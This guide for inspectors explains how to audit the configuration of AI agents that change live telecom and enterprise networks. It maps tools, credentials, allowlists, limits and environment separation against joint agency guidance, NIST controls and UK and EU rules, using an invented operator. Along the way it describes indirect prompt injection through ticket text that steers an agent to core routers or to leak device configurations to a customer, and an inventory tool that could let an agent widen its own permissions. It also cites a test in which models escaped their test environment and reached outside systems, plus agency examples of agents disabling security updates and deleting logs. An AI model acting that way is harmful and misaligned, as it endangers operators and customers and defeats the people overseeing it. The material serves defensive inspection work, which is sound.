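# Inspecting the configuration of AI agents in network operations: tools, credentials, allowlists, limits and environment separation

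## How AI agents work in network operations, and what an inspector examines

An AI agent in network operations is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools, with or without human approval. A tool is a function that performs a task, such as reading a device's logs or applying a configuration change. Telecom operators and large companies use these agents to work out why a link has failed or a mobile site has slowed down, and some now let the agent change settings on equipment carrying customers' traffic.

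An inspector may be an internal auditor, a customer's assessor or someone from a regulator. The inspector examines the set-up around the model: which tools it can call, what its passwords and keys give access to, which of its actions are blocked, how much it can change in an hour, and whether its test copy can reach the live network. The aim is to find out what the agent can do, which may differ from what its designers wrote down.

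### The operations centre and its devices

Operators watch their networks from a network operations centre, staffed day and night. Switches, routers and radio sites send it alarms, counters and logs. Engineers sort the alarms, work out which share a cause, open a ticket, and fix the fault remotely or send a technician. Much of this work is searching. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical job as a chain of queries and actions with details missing, whose context is in work orders, manuals and handover notes. Language models suit this work because they can handle both written text and procedures.

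Fixing a fault remotely usually means changing a device's configuration, the stored settings that determine which ports are on, where traffic goes and who may log in. There are three common ways to change these settings.

- On the command line, an engineer logs in to the device and types commands. The commands differ between manufacturers, and on many devices each line takes effect as soon as the engineer enters it.
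- With NETCONF, a standard protocol, a program sends the change as structured data. Where the device supports it, the program can have the whole change validated before any of it takes effect. RESTCONF does much the same over web requests.
- A controller is a central program that holds a picture of many devices. The engineer asks it for a result, and it works out the settings and pushes them to every device concerned.

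All three run over the management network, which operators use to log in to and configure their equipment. Their risks differ because an administrator's command-line session can do nearly anything the device supports, while one request to a controller may change hundreds of devices.

Bilal and colleagues also cite studies of internet routing in which minor policy errors spread across whole systems, and updates that ended in a correct state but passed through an unsafe one because the steps were in the wrong order. Operators therefore had checks, staged rollouts and ways to undo changes long before language models, and they had automation as well. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, trace that automation from hand-written scripts, through programmable controllers fed by live measurements, to today's agents. They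 argue that the amount of automation in a system is a poor guide to whether anyone should trust it to change the network.

### From model to device

A language model only produces text, which has to pass through two more layers before it can change a switch. The first is software that sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools, then checks the reply for requests to use them. It passes any request to the second layer, a tool server, which is the program that offers tools to the agent and runs them. The tool server logs in to the device, does the work and returns the result as text, which goes back to the model for the next step. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard announced in November 2024.

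*Applicability of MCP for the Network Management* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force by staff of Huawei, Nokia, Telefónica, Deutsche Telekom and Orange, and is a work in progress, not a standard. In the example, a user asks for a routing protocol on all core switches in a Beijing data centre. The model returns the name of a tool, a list of device addresses and the commands to run, and the tool server runs the commands on each device in turn.

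In the sample code, the description of the tool for checking a device's status limits requests to three named measurements. The tool for configuring devices accepts any commands as free text. The tool server stores the devices' administrator passwords, so the model never handles them. The configuration tool has a field for choosing a credential, but the code ignores it and always logs in with the stored administrator account. The code is an illustration, not a product, but an inspector who read only the configuration tool's description would misunderstand whose authority it uses.

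### One fault, from alarm to change

Tarnbrook Telecom, an invented regional operator, has 1,200 access switches, which connect customers' premises, and 40 core routers, which carry everyone's traffic between towns. It also has a lab of 12 devices for testing. Tarnbrook's agent diagnoses link faults. It may respond by resetting a port or reapplying an approved interface template (the standard block of settings for that type of port), but only on access switches. An engineer handles everything else.

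Suppose a business customer's connection starts dropping packets one night. The table traces the fault through the system and marks each point where a setting determines what the agent can do.

| What happens | The setting that decides |
|---|---|
| An access switch reports errors on the customer's port, and the monitoring system starts the agent. | Which alarms start a run |
| The surrounding software sends the model the alarm, the ticket, a repair guide and the list of tools. | Which tools are on the list, and whose writing reaches the model |
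| The model asks for the port's counters and current settings, and the tool server fetches them. | Which devices the account used for reading can log in to |
| The model finds that the port's speed setting no longer matches the template, and asks to reapply the template. | Whether the tool accepts only a port and a template name, or any commands |
| A check outside the model compares the request with the action allowlist, a list of permitted actions; it refuses anything not on the list. | Which actions the list holds, and for which devices |
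| An approval gate lets the change run only if a trusted record authorises it. Here that is the change record, the entry stating what was approved, for which device and when. | Whether a missing or expired record really blocks the change |
| A counter compares the agent's recent changes with its operational limit, a cap on how many, how fast, how widely or how long it may act. | The size of the cap, and what happens at the cap |
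| The tool server logs in over the management network and applies the template. | What the account used for writing allows, and which devices the connection reaches |
| The tool server watches the port and, if the errors continue, performs a rollback: it returns the device to its last known good configuration. | What triggers the rollback, and how long the watch lasts |

Suppose the model requests the same template on a core router. This could happen because the inventory lists the router as a switch, or because someone hid instructions in the text of a ticket, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. The instruction in Tarnbrook's prompt to work only on access switches affects what the model is likely to request, but it doesn't control what the tool server will run. If the allowlist checks the device as well as the action, it blocks the request. If it checks only the action's name,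 the request goes through, and the writing account's permissions may be the only remaining safeguard.

Like a prompt, a tool label such as "approval required" can't block an action unless a program outside the model enforces it. Yang and colleagues propose labelling each tool with its risk, whether it supports rollback and whether it needs human approval. Agents would use these labels for planning, while separate enforcement points would apply the policy.

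An agent's effective permission is what it can actually do, given all its tools, credentials and checks together. The settings in the table are spread across half a dozen systems, probably run by different teams, and no single screen shows their combined effect. Most of the inspector's job is working out the effective permission from these settings.

### Four levels of authority

How much an inspector has to check depends on how much authority the agent holds. Bilal and colleagues sort agents into four levels by the tools they may use.

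- A read-only assistant searches, retrieves, summarises and suggests queries. Its mistakes mostly waste time or mislead the engineer who reads them.
- An analyst runs diagnostic queries itself, keeps several explanations in play and reports a likely cause with pointers to its evidence. Any change is left to people.
- A planner with limited write access drafts a change and can also apply it, but only through an approved set of safe actions, and only after checks outside the model.
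- A closed-loop controller detects, diagnoses, repairs and verifies continuously within a narrow range of actions, under automated rollback, constant monitoring and periodic audits.

Tarnbrook's agent is a planner with limited write access. The important distinction is between agents that can execute changes, as this one can, and read-only assistants. Once an agent has even one tool that executes a change, Bilal and colleagues treat verification, rollout, rollback and audit as binding, whereas some of them would be optional or pointless for a read-only assistant. An inspector can't tell whether a system can execute changes from the word "agent" in a procurement document or from the choice of model.

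These levels describe permissions and are separate from the six-step scale (0 to 5) that TM Forum, a telecom industry association, uses to grade how autonomous a network is. A network can rate highly on that scale because of conventional automation, even if its language-model agent only reads logs.

### The assurance contract

For each level, Bilal and colleagues write down what ought to surround the agent, as an "assurance contract" with five parts:

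C = (T, R, G, U, B)

T is the set of permitted tools, which either read, propose (for example, by drafting a plan or a configuration change) or execute. The distinction between proposing and executing matters because an agent that can draft any change but apply none is much safer than it looks from its list of abilities. Tarnbrook's agent has exactly two actions in the execute group.

R is the evidence the agent must collect before it concludes or acts. For Tarnbrook, this might be the port's counters and settings, read within the last few minutes so that the agent does not repair a fault that has already cleared.

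G is the set of gates, the checks that no executed action may bypass. Each gate takes the proposed action, the evidence so far, the operator's policy and a set of invariants, and returns 1 to allow the action or 0 to refuse it. Invariants are properties that must always hold, such as "no customer's traffic reaches another customer".

U covers rollout (how a change spreads from the first device to the rest), rollback (how the operator undoes it) and audit (what record it leaves).

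B is the set of budgets that cap the agent's tool calls, the text it consumes, the time it takes and the risk it runs. The first three are counters, and an inspector can read their values from a settings file. The risk budget requires the probability that an action breaks policy to stay below a threshold ε. It is harder to check, because the number in the risk field means very little unless someone has estimated that probability over a stated range of incidents, using an independent test of what counts as a violation.

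What makes the scheme useful for inspection is that the contract applies to the record of a run. Bilal and colleagues define an evidence trace as the ordered list of tool calls and their outputs,

E = ((τ₁, y₁), …, (τₙ, yₙ)),

where each τ is a call with its arguments and each y is what came back. A run satisfies the contract if its trace contains all the evidence in R, stays within B, includes no executed action for which the gate did not return 1, and follows the rollout, rollback and audit duties in U. Given honest logs, a person who knows nothing about language models can check most of that.

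A gate guarantees only the properties it models, so an approved change can still go wrong if the evidence was stale, the checker had a bug or the device misbehaved. Bilal and colleagues call the contract a "proposed reporting and design template" and say that not every part has been implemented or validated at every level. Nobody has tested it as a whole. They identified 13 operational systems with published evaluations: one read-only assistant, seven analysts and five planners with limited write access. None was a closed-loop controller with independently assured control, and none of the evaluations covered the full sequence of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback. An inspector can best use the contract as a list of places to look. It is not official guidance, and a finding that an operator "fails the contract" would carry no weight by itself.

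### How far operators had gone by late 2026

*Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III*, published in August 2026 by the mobile operators' alliance NGMN, puts most service providers at TM Forum Level 2 or 3, where automation handles tasks within separate parts of the network and people at least approve decisions. The next target is Level 4, with minimal human intervention. In the chipmaker NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom*, 88% of organisations similarly placed themselves between Levels 1 and 3.

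Deutsche Telekom has published one of the clearer accounts of an agent acting on a live network, its RAN Guardian agent, which monitors the radio network during large events in Germany. Geelen reports in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, a company statement from early 2026, that the agent autonomously triggered more than 100 remediation actions in its first month, at Christmas markets. During Carnival, 611 mobile sites served the events the agent had identified, and it adjusted the five that hit peak load. The company planned the first production releases of MINDR, a wider system covering the whole network, for later that year. The statement does not describe the permissions that allowed the agent to take these actions, which an inspector would examine first.

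Other operators describe giving agents less autonomy. AT&T (2025) wrote that agents plan and execute a task from beginning to end "with human guidance and intervention when needed". Converge Digest described stricter controls in the same programme, reporting that the network engineering agents correlate measurements and propose resolutions, and that all workflows enforce human approval points. Those two descriptions could fit quite different configurations. In TahawulTech's *What role will AI Agents play in network operations?*, BT Group's head of mobile networks, Reza Rahnama, expects agents to become a powerful tool but thinks it is too early to go further. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet of Orange described agents progressing from assisting people to recommending actions, then acting within defined boundaries, and eventually orchestrating work across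 the network, with operators earning trust at each step.

A survey of enterprise networks suggests bolder use of AI agents. Cisco, which sells network equipment and promotes agent-run operations under the name AgenticOps, surveyed 1,000 IT and network leaders with the research firm Omdia. Desmond (2026), in *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role*, reports from the September results that 51% said they use agents in production to take corrective action in real time, and 80% were comfortable with a high or fully autonomous role for AI. That 80% consists of 56% who want a human to approve the actions and 24% who would accept no oversight.

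The AI-Native Telco Index covers 56 telecom operators. It used evidence published up to 30 June 2026 and recorded a deployment only if the operator had shown something running (TelecomTV, *New report identifies the AI-native telco frontrunners*, 2026). By that standard, it found few genuinely agentic systems in production. Pearce's *Deploying agentic AI in live networks* (2026) reports that an industry panel in September took this result as its starting point. In November, Pearce's *Autonomous networks are one thing* (2026) still described agents as analysing data, identifying faults and recommending actions, with execution without people as the longer-term ambition.

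The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Cisco surveyed enterprises and the index covers telecom operators. Survey respondents can also count a tool as "agentic" when an index compiler would not, and an operator may run tools it has never written about. For telecom networks, the index is probably the better guide, because the survey relies on self-reports and its sponsor has a product to sell. An inspector can't learn from either source what a particular agent can do. An operator may sincerely believe that its agent only analyses the network, but have given it an account with write access.

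### Inspecting the configuration and evaluating the model

Evaluating a model means measuring how well it does the work, such as how often it finds the true cause of a fault or how often planted text in a ticket misleads it. These rates apply to the model version and cases tested. Even then, according to Bilal and colleagues, operational results should be attributed to the whole system unless someone has isolated the model's contribution from that of the prompts, tools and control logic around it.

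An inspector assumes that the model will sometimes be wrong and establishes what can happen when it is. If Tarnbrook swaps in a better model, its diagnoses may improve, but an account that could log in to core routers still can. The agent can also become more dangerous without any change to the model, as when an engineer widens that account's permissions to get through a busy weekend and forgets to narrow them again. This is drift, the gap that opens over time between the approved configuration and the one in force, and benchmarks of the model do not detect it.

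Neither configuration inspection nor model evaluation replaces the other. If the agent at Tarnbrook misreads a log and resets a healthy port on an access switch, cutting off a customer who had no fault, every control could still be working perfectly, because the agent is allowed to reset that port. A configuration inspector can establish how many devices or customers one wrong action can affect (its blast radius) and how many such resets the agent could make before a limit stopped it. Whoever evaluates the model has to estimate how often the agent will misread a log.

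## The rules and guidance an inspector measures against

Suppose an inspector finds that Tarnbrook's agent can log in to a core router. The inspector can report this as a failing only if it violates a criterion, such as a law, a standard, a customer's contract or Tarnbrook's own policy. As of late 2026, the most detailed official guidance on agents is voluntary, while the laws that bind telecom operators cover security, access and automation in general. Inspectors therefore often have to work out how a rule written for engineers and scripts applies to an agent.

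### Joint guidance from six cyber agencies

The main official text on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate issued in May 2026 with CISA and the NSA from the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure and industry. It is not binding, although a customer could write parts of it into a contract.

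The agencies sort the risks of agents into five kinds.

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs. In the agencies' example, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, inherits the agent's broad access and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made the payments.
- Design and configuration risks come from decisions made during set-up, such as checking permissions only when the agent starts, or letting an allowlist go out of date.
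- Behaviour risks include an agent reaching its goal in a way nobody wanted. An agent told to maximise uptime might turn off security updates to avoid reboots.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components. A small fault in how agents hand over tasks can cause repeated planning and tool calls until the system runs short of resources.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct which component caused an action, often because the logs are scattered.

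The harm from an agent's bad behaviour depends partly on its configuration. The agencies describe a patching agent that deletes firewall logs because a user outside the IT group slipped the request into an ordinary instruction. The agent could delete them only because someone had given it write access across the file system.

An inspector can turn several of the recommendations almost directly into questions. The agencies want each agent to have its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. At Tarnbrook, that would rule out running the agent under an engineer's login. The agencies also want the operator to keep a registry of agents, compare it periodically with the agents running, and refuse any agent or key missing from it.

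Agents should use only tools and versions on an approved list, and someone should regularly verify that these are secure. The version matters because an update to a tool server can add a function, or widen an existing one, without changing the tool's name.

The agencies also want a central policy service to check the agent's identity and authorisation on every request. Otherwise an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that is no longer valid. If Tarnbrook's change record expires at 02:00 and the agent began its run at 01:50, a request it makes at 02:05 should fail.

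The agencies recommend separating high-risk agents from other systems and placing agents in enclaves "with no write access to logs". This is best read as requiring that another component, such as the tool server, write the record, and that the agent be unable to alter or delete it. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

These items name the controls to have but are vague about their settings. The agencies give no maximum number of changes per hour and no retention period for logs, and they don't say how often "regularly" means. They address the advice on identities and approved tools mainly to developers and vendors, but they suggest that operators refer to it when choosing an agent. The inspector can therefore reasonably ask an operator that bought its agent whether anyone consulted this advice, even if the operator considers those items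 the supplier's job.

### "Low-risk tasks" and live networks

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Some operators were already using agents for more than this. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian agent, for example, was acting on a live mobile network some months before the guidance came out. The agencies also note that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure.

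The agencies don't define "low-risk", so it is unclear how far the two conflict. They ask organisations to classify each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also recommend human approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets. For high-stakes actions, they recommend both human approval and agreement among several agents, which would serve no purpose if every agent kept to low-risk tasks.

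In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. It was responding to a test in which OpenAI's models, running without their usual safeguards, left their test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Tarnbrook could reasonably argue that resetting one port on an access switch is low-risk, because it affects one customer for a short time. But the agent itself is not low-risk if its account can also reconfigure core routers. An inspector should ask for the written classification and compare it with the agent's effective permission. If there is no classification, the inspector can fairly record that as a finding against the guidance. Using an agent on a live network is not in itself a breach, since the guidance is voluntary.

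### Turning general security controls into questions about an agent

Many inspectors will already know SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its full title is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). US federal agencies must apply controls from it to their systems, and other organisations adopt it by choice or because a contract requires it. It has no controls specific to AI agents, but four of its topics apply well to them.

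**Least privilege (AC-6).** Users, and processes acting on their behalf, should have only the access their assigned tasks require. This includes agents. The inspector lists every device and operation the agent's account can reach, then crosses off those the agent needs to reset a port or reapply a template, and whatever remains is excess privilege.

**Access restrictions for change (CM-5).** An organisation has to define, approve and enforce who may change a system. For an agent, it is useful to count the routes by which it can make a change. Tarnbrook's approval gate may work perfectly on the tool server, but if the agent's account can also send requests straight to a network controller, the restriction covers only one of the two routes.

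**Least functionality (CM-7)** means that a system should provide only the functions it needs. Suppose Tarnbrook's tool server came with a general command-line tool, and an engineer's only response was to add an instruction to the model's prompt not to use it. The tool would still be available, so Tarnbrook would have to remove it or disable it on the server to meet the control.

Under AU-3, each audit record should show what happened, when and where, what caused it, how it turned out and who was involved. Under AU-9, the organisation has to protect these records from tampering. Recording who was involved is the difficult part. If a switch logs only that "netadmin" changed a port, the entry doesn't show whether an engineer or the agent did it, or which change record authorised it.

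The catalogue leaves many values blank for each organisation to fill in. NIST can narrow those choices with an overlay, which selects controls for a particular type of system, adapts them, adds guidance and fills in some of the values. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says that SP 800-53 provides a common technical foundation for managing risk in AI systems, with methods similar to those for any other software. NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for several agents working together.

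NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists two overlays for AI agents as proposed uses. When NIST last updated the page, on 20 October 2026, it had not posted a draft of either. It had released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI, the kind that forecasts or classifies, in January 2026.

The October update also changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS, because an executive order of 29 September required federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". An inspector may therefore see "SI agent" in newer US documents, where it means the same as "AI agent". NIST has not yet written the agent overlay, so for now a finding can cite the controls in SP 800-53 itself but not the overlay.

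### The UK's telecoms security rules

The UK has the most detailed telecom criteria of those covered here, set out in three layers. The Communications Act 2003, which Parliament amended in 2021, places general security duties on public telecoms providers. The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 turn these duties into specific requirements, including appropriate and proportionate measures in the "procurement, configuration, management and testing of equipment". The Act and the Regulations are both binding, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a provider that breaks them.

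The third layer is the *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) revised and reissued on 14 July 2026. The code is guidance, so a provider may meet its duties in another way, but Ofcom can require it to explain why. Ofcom and the courts must take relevant parts of the code into account. The code applies to providers with relevant turnover of at least £50 million, and those below £1 billion (Tier 2) have more time to complete some measures. If Tarnbrook were a UK company with a turnover of £150 million, it would be in Tier 2. The code is optional for companies running private networks.

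The regulations don't name AI agents, and the code covers them only as a form of automation. According to DSIT's *Explanatory memorandum to the revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2026* (2026), the revision added guidance on network automation, in line with the National Cyber Security Centre's existing advice on machine learning, but did not change the law. Software that diagnoses a fault and applies a configuration template is automation in the ordinary sense of the word.

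#### Whether the agent counts as critical

A Security Critical Function is one whose operation is likely to have a material impact on all or a material part of the network. A Network Oversight Function oversees and controls Security Critical Functions. The change log for the *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) shows that the government added automation as a likely example of both.

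In *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022*, the government reports that some operators and suppliers feared providers would have to classify automation tools as critical without adequate justification. The final code applies the labels to tools that can affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the entire network or a material part of it.

The classification therefore depends on what the agent's permissions actually allow. If Tarnbrook's agent can only reset single ports on access switches, and only at a slow rate, the company can make a good case that it falls outside both labels. That case fails if the agent's account also works on the core routers, even if the agent has never accessed one.

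For a Network Oversight Function, DSIT expects the provider to isolate the network used to manage it, have a limited group of people authorise management access in advance, and monitor changes in real time. The function should also reach services such as software updates only over internally facing interfaces. DSIT doesn't say how that last measure applies to an agent whose model runs in a public cloud, so an inspector would need to see how the operator connects to the model and why it considers the connection acceptable.

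#### Measures with dates

The code's most useful measures for an inspector concern privileged access, and providers should complete them by 31 March 2027. Operational changes must follow a formal process except in emergencies or outages. Privileged access must be temporary and tied to a ticket with a specific purpose, and must end automatically when the ticket closes. Providers should record everything done in a privileged session and separate the management network for access equipment from the one for core equipment. At Tarnbrook, this separation would put another barrier between the agent and the core routers.

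A permanent administrator account for an agent that runs day and night is hard to reconcile with those measures. The safer reading is that the 2027 date applies to the agent, because the ticket requirement covers privileged access without limiting it to people. An operator might argue for a later date if the agent uses a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person, because the code's specific measures on those accounts aren't due until 31 December 2029.

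Only one measure with a deadline explicitly covers automation. By 31 December 2028, providers should ensure that the data and software in their automation pipelines come from a trusted source, validate them, and check that the outputs are as expected. Some respondents to the consultation complained that a single high-level measure was too coarse for monitoring compliance. The code's explanatory chapters add more detailed points for providers to consider: who reviews changes to scripts, whether an alarm sounds when an automated process stops, and how easily staff could undo a failed change or return to manual working. Every automated process should also have a named business and operational owner.

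These rules still matter when an operator's agent can only read data. DSIT warns that equipment commonly trusts its management interface, so someone with read-only access may find it fairly easy to gain the ability to change how a device behaves. DSIT prefers providers to extract the data and store it away from the management network. An inspector should therefore ask where an agent gets its data, even if the agent is read-only.

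### European Union law

NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity, covers providers of public telecom networks and services, whatever their size, and many medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. It can therefore apply to an enterprise that uses agents on its own network. The directive works through national laws, so an inspector has to cite the law of the relevant country.

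Article 21 of NIS2 calls for appropriate and proportionate measures, including access control, asset management, supply-chain security and business continuity, and for procedures to assess whether they work. These provisions don't mention AI agents and are much less detailed than the UK code. NIS2 also requires an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. If an agent caused an outage, its operator would need logs good enough to reconstruct what the agent did in time to meet these legal deadlines.

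The EU's AI Act doesn't single out agents either, but its definition of an AI system allows for varying levels of autonomy and is broad enough to include them. Annex III classes as high-risk any AI system intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure. In the Act as adopted in 2024, a safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act gives the example of a system controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Working on a telecom network therefore doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk under this provision.

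Tarnbrook's agent, which repairs individual customer links, probably falls outside that category. An agent that could disrupt emergency calls would be harder to classify. This is a legal question, and an inspector can ask for the operator's written assessment without trying to settle it.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the same new date. From then, an organisation using a high-risk system will need to assign people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. The UK code sets a period of 13 months for logs from network equipment in Security Critical Functions.

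### From criteria to testable questions

Tarnbrook's own approved configuration has to specify how many ports its agent may reset in an hour and which template the agent may apply, because none of these texts does. An inspector therefore checks that a control exists and that its setting matches what the company approved. A matching setting can still be unreasonable, for example if the approved cap is 1,200 switches an hour.

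For each control, the table gives the main criteria, the NIST control or UK measure number if there is one, and a question an inspector could answer by checking a setting or attempting an action. "Joint guidance" means the six agencies' text.

| Control | Criterion | Question at Tarnbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Joint guidance: a distinct identity for each agent, listed in a registry | Does the agent use an account that no person or other program uses, and does the tool server refuse an unregistered key? |
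| Tool access | Joint guidance: approved tools and versions; NIST CM-7 | Do the tools and versions on the running server match the approved list, with nothing extra? |
| Credential scope | NIST AC-6; DSIT M11.05 and M11.07 | Does the writing account fail on a core router, and does its access end when the ticket closes? |
| Management network access | DSIT M11.17 and M11.18: separate access and core, allow only necessary connections | Can the tool server open any connection to a core router? |
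| Action allowlist | Joint guidance: restrict agents to authorised actions | Does the allowlist refuse a third action on an access switch, and an approved action on a core router? |
| Approval gate | NIST CM-5; DSIT M11.01; joint guidance: check every request | Does the gate refuse a change whose record is missing, expired or for another device? |
| Operational limit | Joint guidance: limit resource use and interrupt long-running tasks | What happens to the first request above the cap, and can the agent reset the counter? |
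| Rollback | Joint guidance: make actions reversible; DSIT: consider how easily staff can undo a failed change | If errors continue after a template change, does the switch return to its last known good configuration? |
| Environment separation | Joint guidance: test in a sandbox, isolate and segment agents | From the lab, can the test agent reach a live switch or use a live credential? |
| Logs | NIST AU-3 and AU-9; DSIT M16.08; joint guidance: no write access for agents | Can someone trace a port reset to the agent, the run and the change record, and does an attempt by the agent to edit that entry fail? |
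| Drift detection | DSIT M16.16: collect and audit equipment configurations automatically | If an engineer makes an unapproved change to a test switch, does anyone receive an alert? |
| Ownership | DSIT: a named business and operational owner for each automated process | Who are the agent's owners, and did they approve the permissions now in force? |

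## Tool access: what the agent can call

Tarnbrook's approved configuration lists nine tools for its agent. Six read data, one drafts a change for an engineer, and the other two reset a port and reapply an interface template. When the inspector queries the running tool server for its list, it returns 14. One of the extra five accepts any command for any device the server can log in to. The tool server came with all 14, and the engineer who wrote the configuration document listed only the nine in the design, with no intent to conceal the others.

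### How an agent finds and calls a tool

The software around the model first sends the tool server a request named `tools/list`. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the page of the current specification that defines this exchange, each entry in the reply has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which sets out the arguments the tool accepts. Tarnbrook's entry for its template tool might look like this:

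```json
{
  "name": "apply_template",
  "description": "Reapply an approved template to one port on an access switch.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "device": {"type": "string"},
      "port": {"type": "string"},
      "template": {"type": "string", "enum": ["business-1g", "business-10g"]}
    },
    "required": ["device", "port", "template"],
    "additionalProperties": false
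  }
}
```

The model uses the description to decide whether the tool suits the task. The schema limits `template` to two values and rules out undeclared arguments. The description says "on an access switch", but that doesn't prevent the model from passing a core router's name, because the schema accepts any string for `device`.

When the model asks for a tool, the surrounding software sends the tool's name and arguments to the server in a `tools/call` request. If the tool doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error instead of a result. If the tool fails while running, for example because a value is out of range, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing these flagged errors to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again. The logs may therefore show a failed call followed by several variations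 of it.

### Exporting the live list

The inspector needs the list of tools from the running server, because design documents and suppliers' manuals may describe a different version. For example, the router maker Juniper publishes a server for its own equipment, and the number of tools on it has grown quickly. Juniper's *CLAUDE.md*, an earlier project file, listed six. In *Network Automation with AI and Junos MCP Server*, Ganjian (2025) connected to the server in a lab and found seven. A third-party page, skills.sh's *junos network*, lists ten.

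The documentation for Juniper's *Junos MCP Server* includes a short command that requests the tool list over HTTP with an access token. It also gives the same command without a token, which should fail with error 401. An inspector can ask Tarnbrook's staff to run both against their own server and watch the output. Some details affect whether the export is complete:

- The request should use the agent's own token. A server may tailor its list to the permissions in the token, so an administrator's token could show more tools and an auditor's fewer.
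- Long lists arrive in pages. If the reply contains a `nextCursor` value, there are more tools to fetch.
- The inspector should record the protocol version. The Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes shows that, from the version dated 28 July 2026, a tool list may no longer vary from one connection to another. On an older server, the inspector's connection could receive a different list from the agent's.

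Even a complete export can miss tools, because some agent software has a built-in command shell or web browser that no tool server lists. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post on tool labels, a single injected instruction can cause an agent with unrestricted shell access to leak data, wherever the shell came from. The inspector should also ask for a captured copy of a request to the model, which contains every tool the model can choose from, including built-in ones.

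The comparison with the inventory should cover each entry's description and schema as well as its name. At Tarnbrook, the nine documented tools match, and the other five are these:

| Undocumented tool | Description in the list | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| `run_command` | Run a command on a device | Anything the server's account may do on that device |
| `get_full_config` | Return a device's configuration | Disclosure of passwords and keys stored in it |
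| `start_pipeline` | Start an automation job | Whatever the job changes, under the job's own credentials |
| `update_inventory` | Correct an inventory record | A core router relabelled as an access switch |
| `add_ticket_note` | Add a note to a ticket | Text that the customer can read |

### Classifying each tool by its effect

The inspector next sorts the tools into the groups from Bilal and colleagues' assurance contract: read, propose and execute. A tool's group depends on its effect, and its name may be misleading. `update_inventory` never connects to a device, but it belongs with the execute tools because other checks use the inventory to tell switches from routers. An agent that could edit the inventory could widen its own permissions.

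Diagnostic probes such as ping are harder to classify as read or write, since they send traffic but don't change any settings. *MCP server security*, from the network engineering company CodiLime, describes the company's demonstration system of 47 tools, which puts probes in a separate class between read and write. Tarnbrook could reasonably count them as read tools as long as something limits their number, since an agent stuck in a loop could start thousands of them.

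A tool can also carry annotations, which are optional labels describing its behaviour. The Model Context Protocol specification requires the agent's software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Even a trusted supplier can mislabel a tool, so the inspector, or a programmer working with the inspector, should read the code, starting at the function that handles the call and following it to each point where it affects something else, such as a device login, a web request or a database write.

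Juniper's guide for developers includes a sample tool that takes a text argument and places it after the word "show" in a router command. "Show" commands display information, so the tool looks like a read tool, and it mostly is. But the argument is free text, and Junos, the operating system on Juniper's routers, lets a user end a "show" command with an instruction to save the output to a file.

If the supplier won't provide the code, the inspector can have someone call the tool against a lab device and read the commands in the device's own log. This shows what the tool did with the arguments used in the test, but not what it might do with others.

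#### Tools that start something else

Finding out what an agent can do often requires looking beyond the tool server. Cisco DevNet's *Network MCP Docker Suite* is a collection of ten tool servers for network work. Its creator describes it in Cisco's *From NetDevOps to AgenticOps* as a personal project, not an official Cisco product. One of the ten connects to GitLab, which stores code and runs scripted jobs. In the documented use, the agent starts a dry run, which previews a configuration change without applying it.

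The job's definition in GitLab determines whether it is a dry run. An inspector has to open the definition, see which credentials the job uses and find out who can edit the definition. Suppose `start_pipeline` at Tarnbrook accepts any job name, and one of the jobs loads complete configurations onto core routers. The agent can then change those routers even if the tool server's own account can't log in to them.

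Tools that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. The Model Context Protocol blog post argues that risk is a property of the whole session, because users mix tools from several servers. It quotes a suggestion to mark which tools read private data, which take in untrusted content and which can send data out, and never to allow all three in a run exposed to untrusted content. Tarnbrook's agent has all three. A customer could hide instructions in a ticket that lead the agent to call `get_full_config` and then use `add_ticket_note` to post the result where the customer can read it. A review of only the execute tools would miss this leak, because it doesn't change any device.

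### The free-text command tool

`run_command` takes two strings, a device name and a command. It is only one line in the inventory, but it lets the agent run any command that the server's account may run. Depending on that account, the agent could shut down a port, create a user, turn off logging or erase the configuration. The limits on `apply_template` matter very little while `run_command` is available, because the agent could make the same change without a template.

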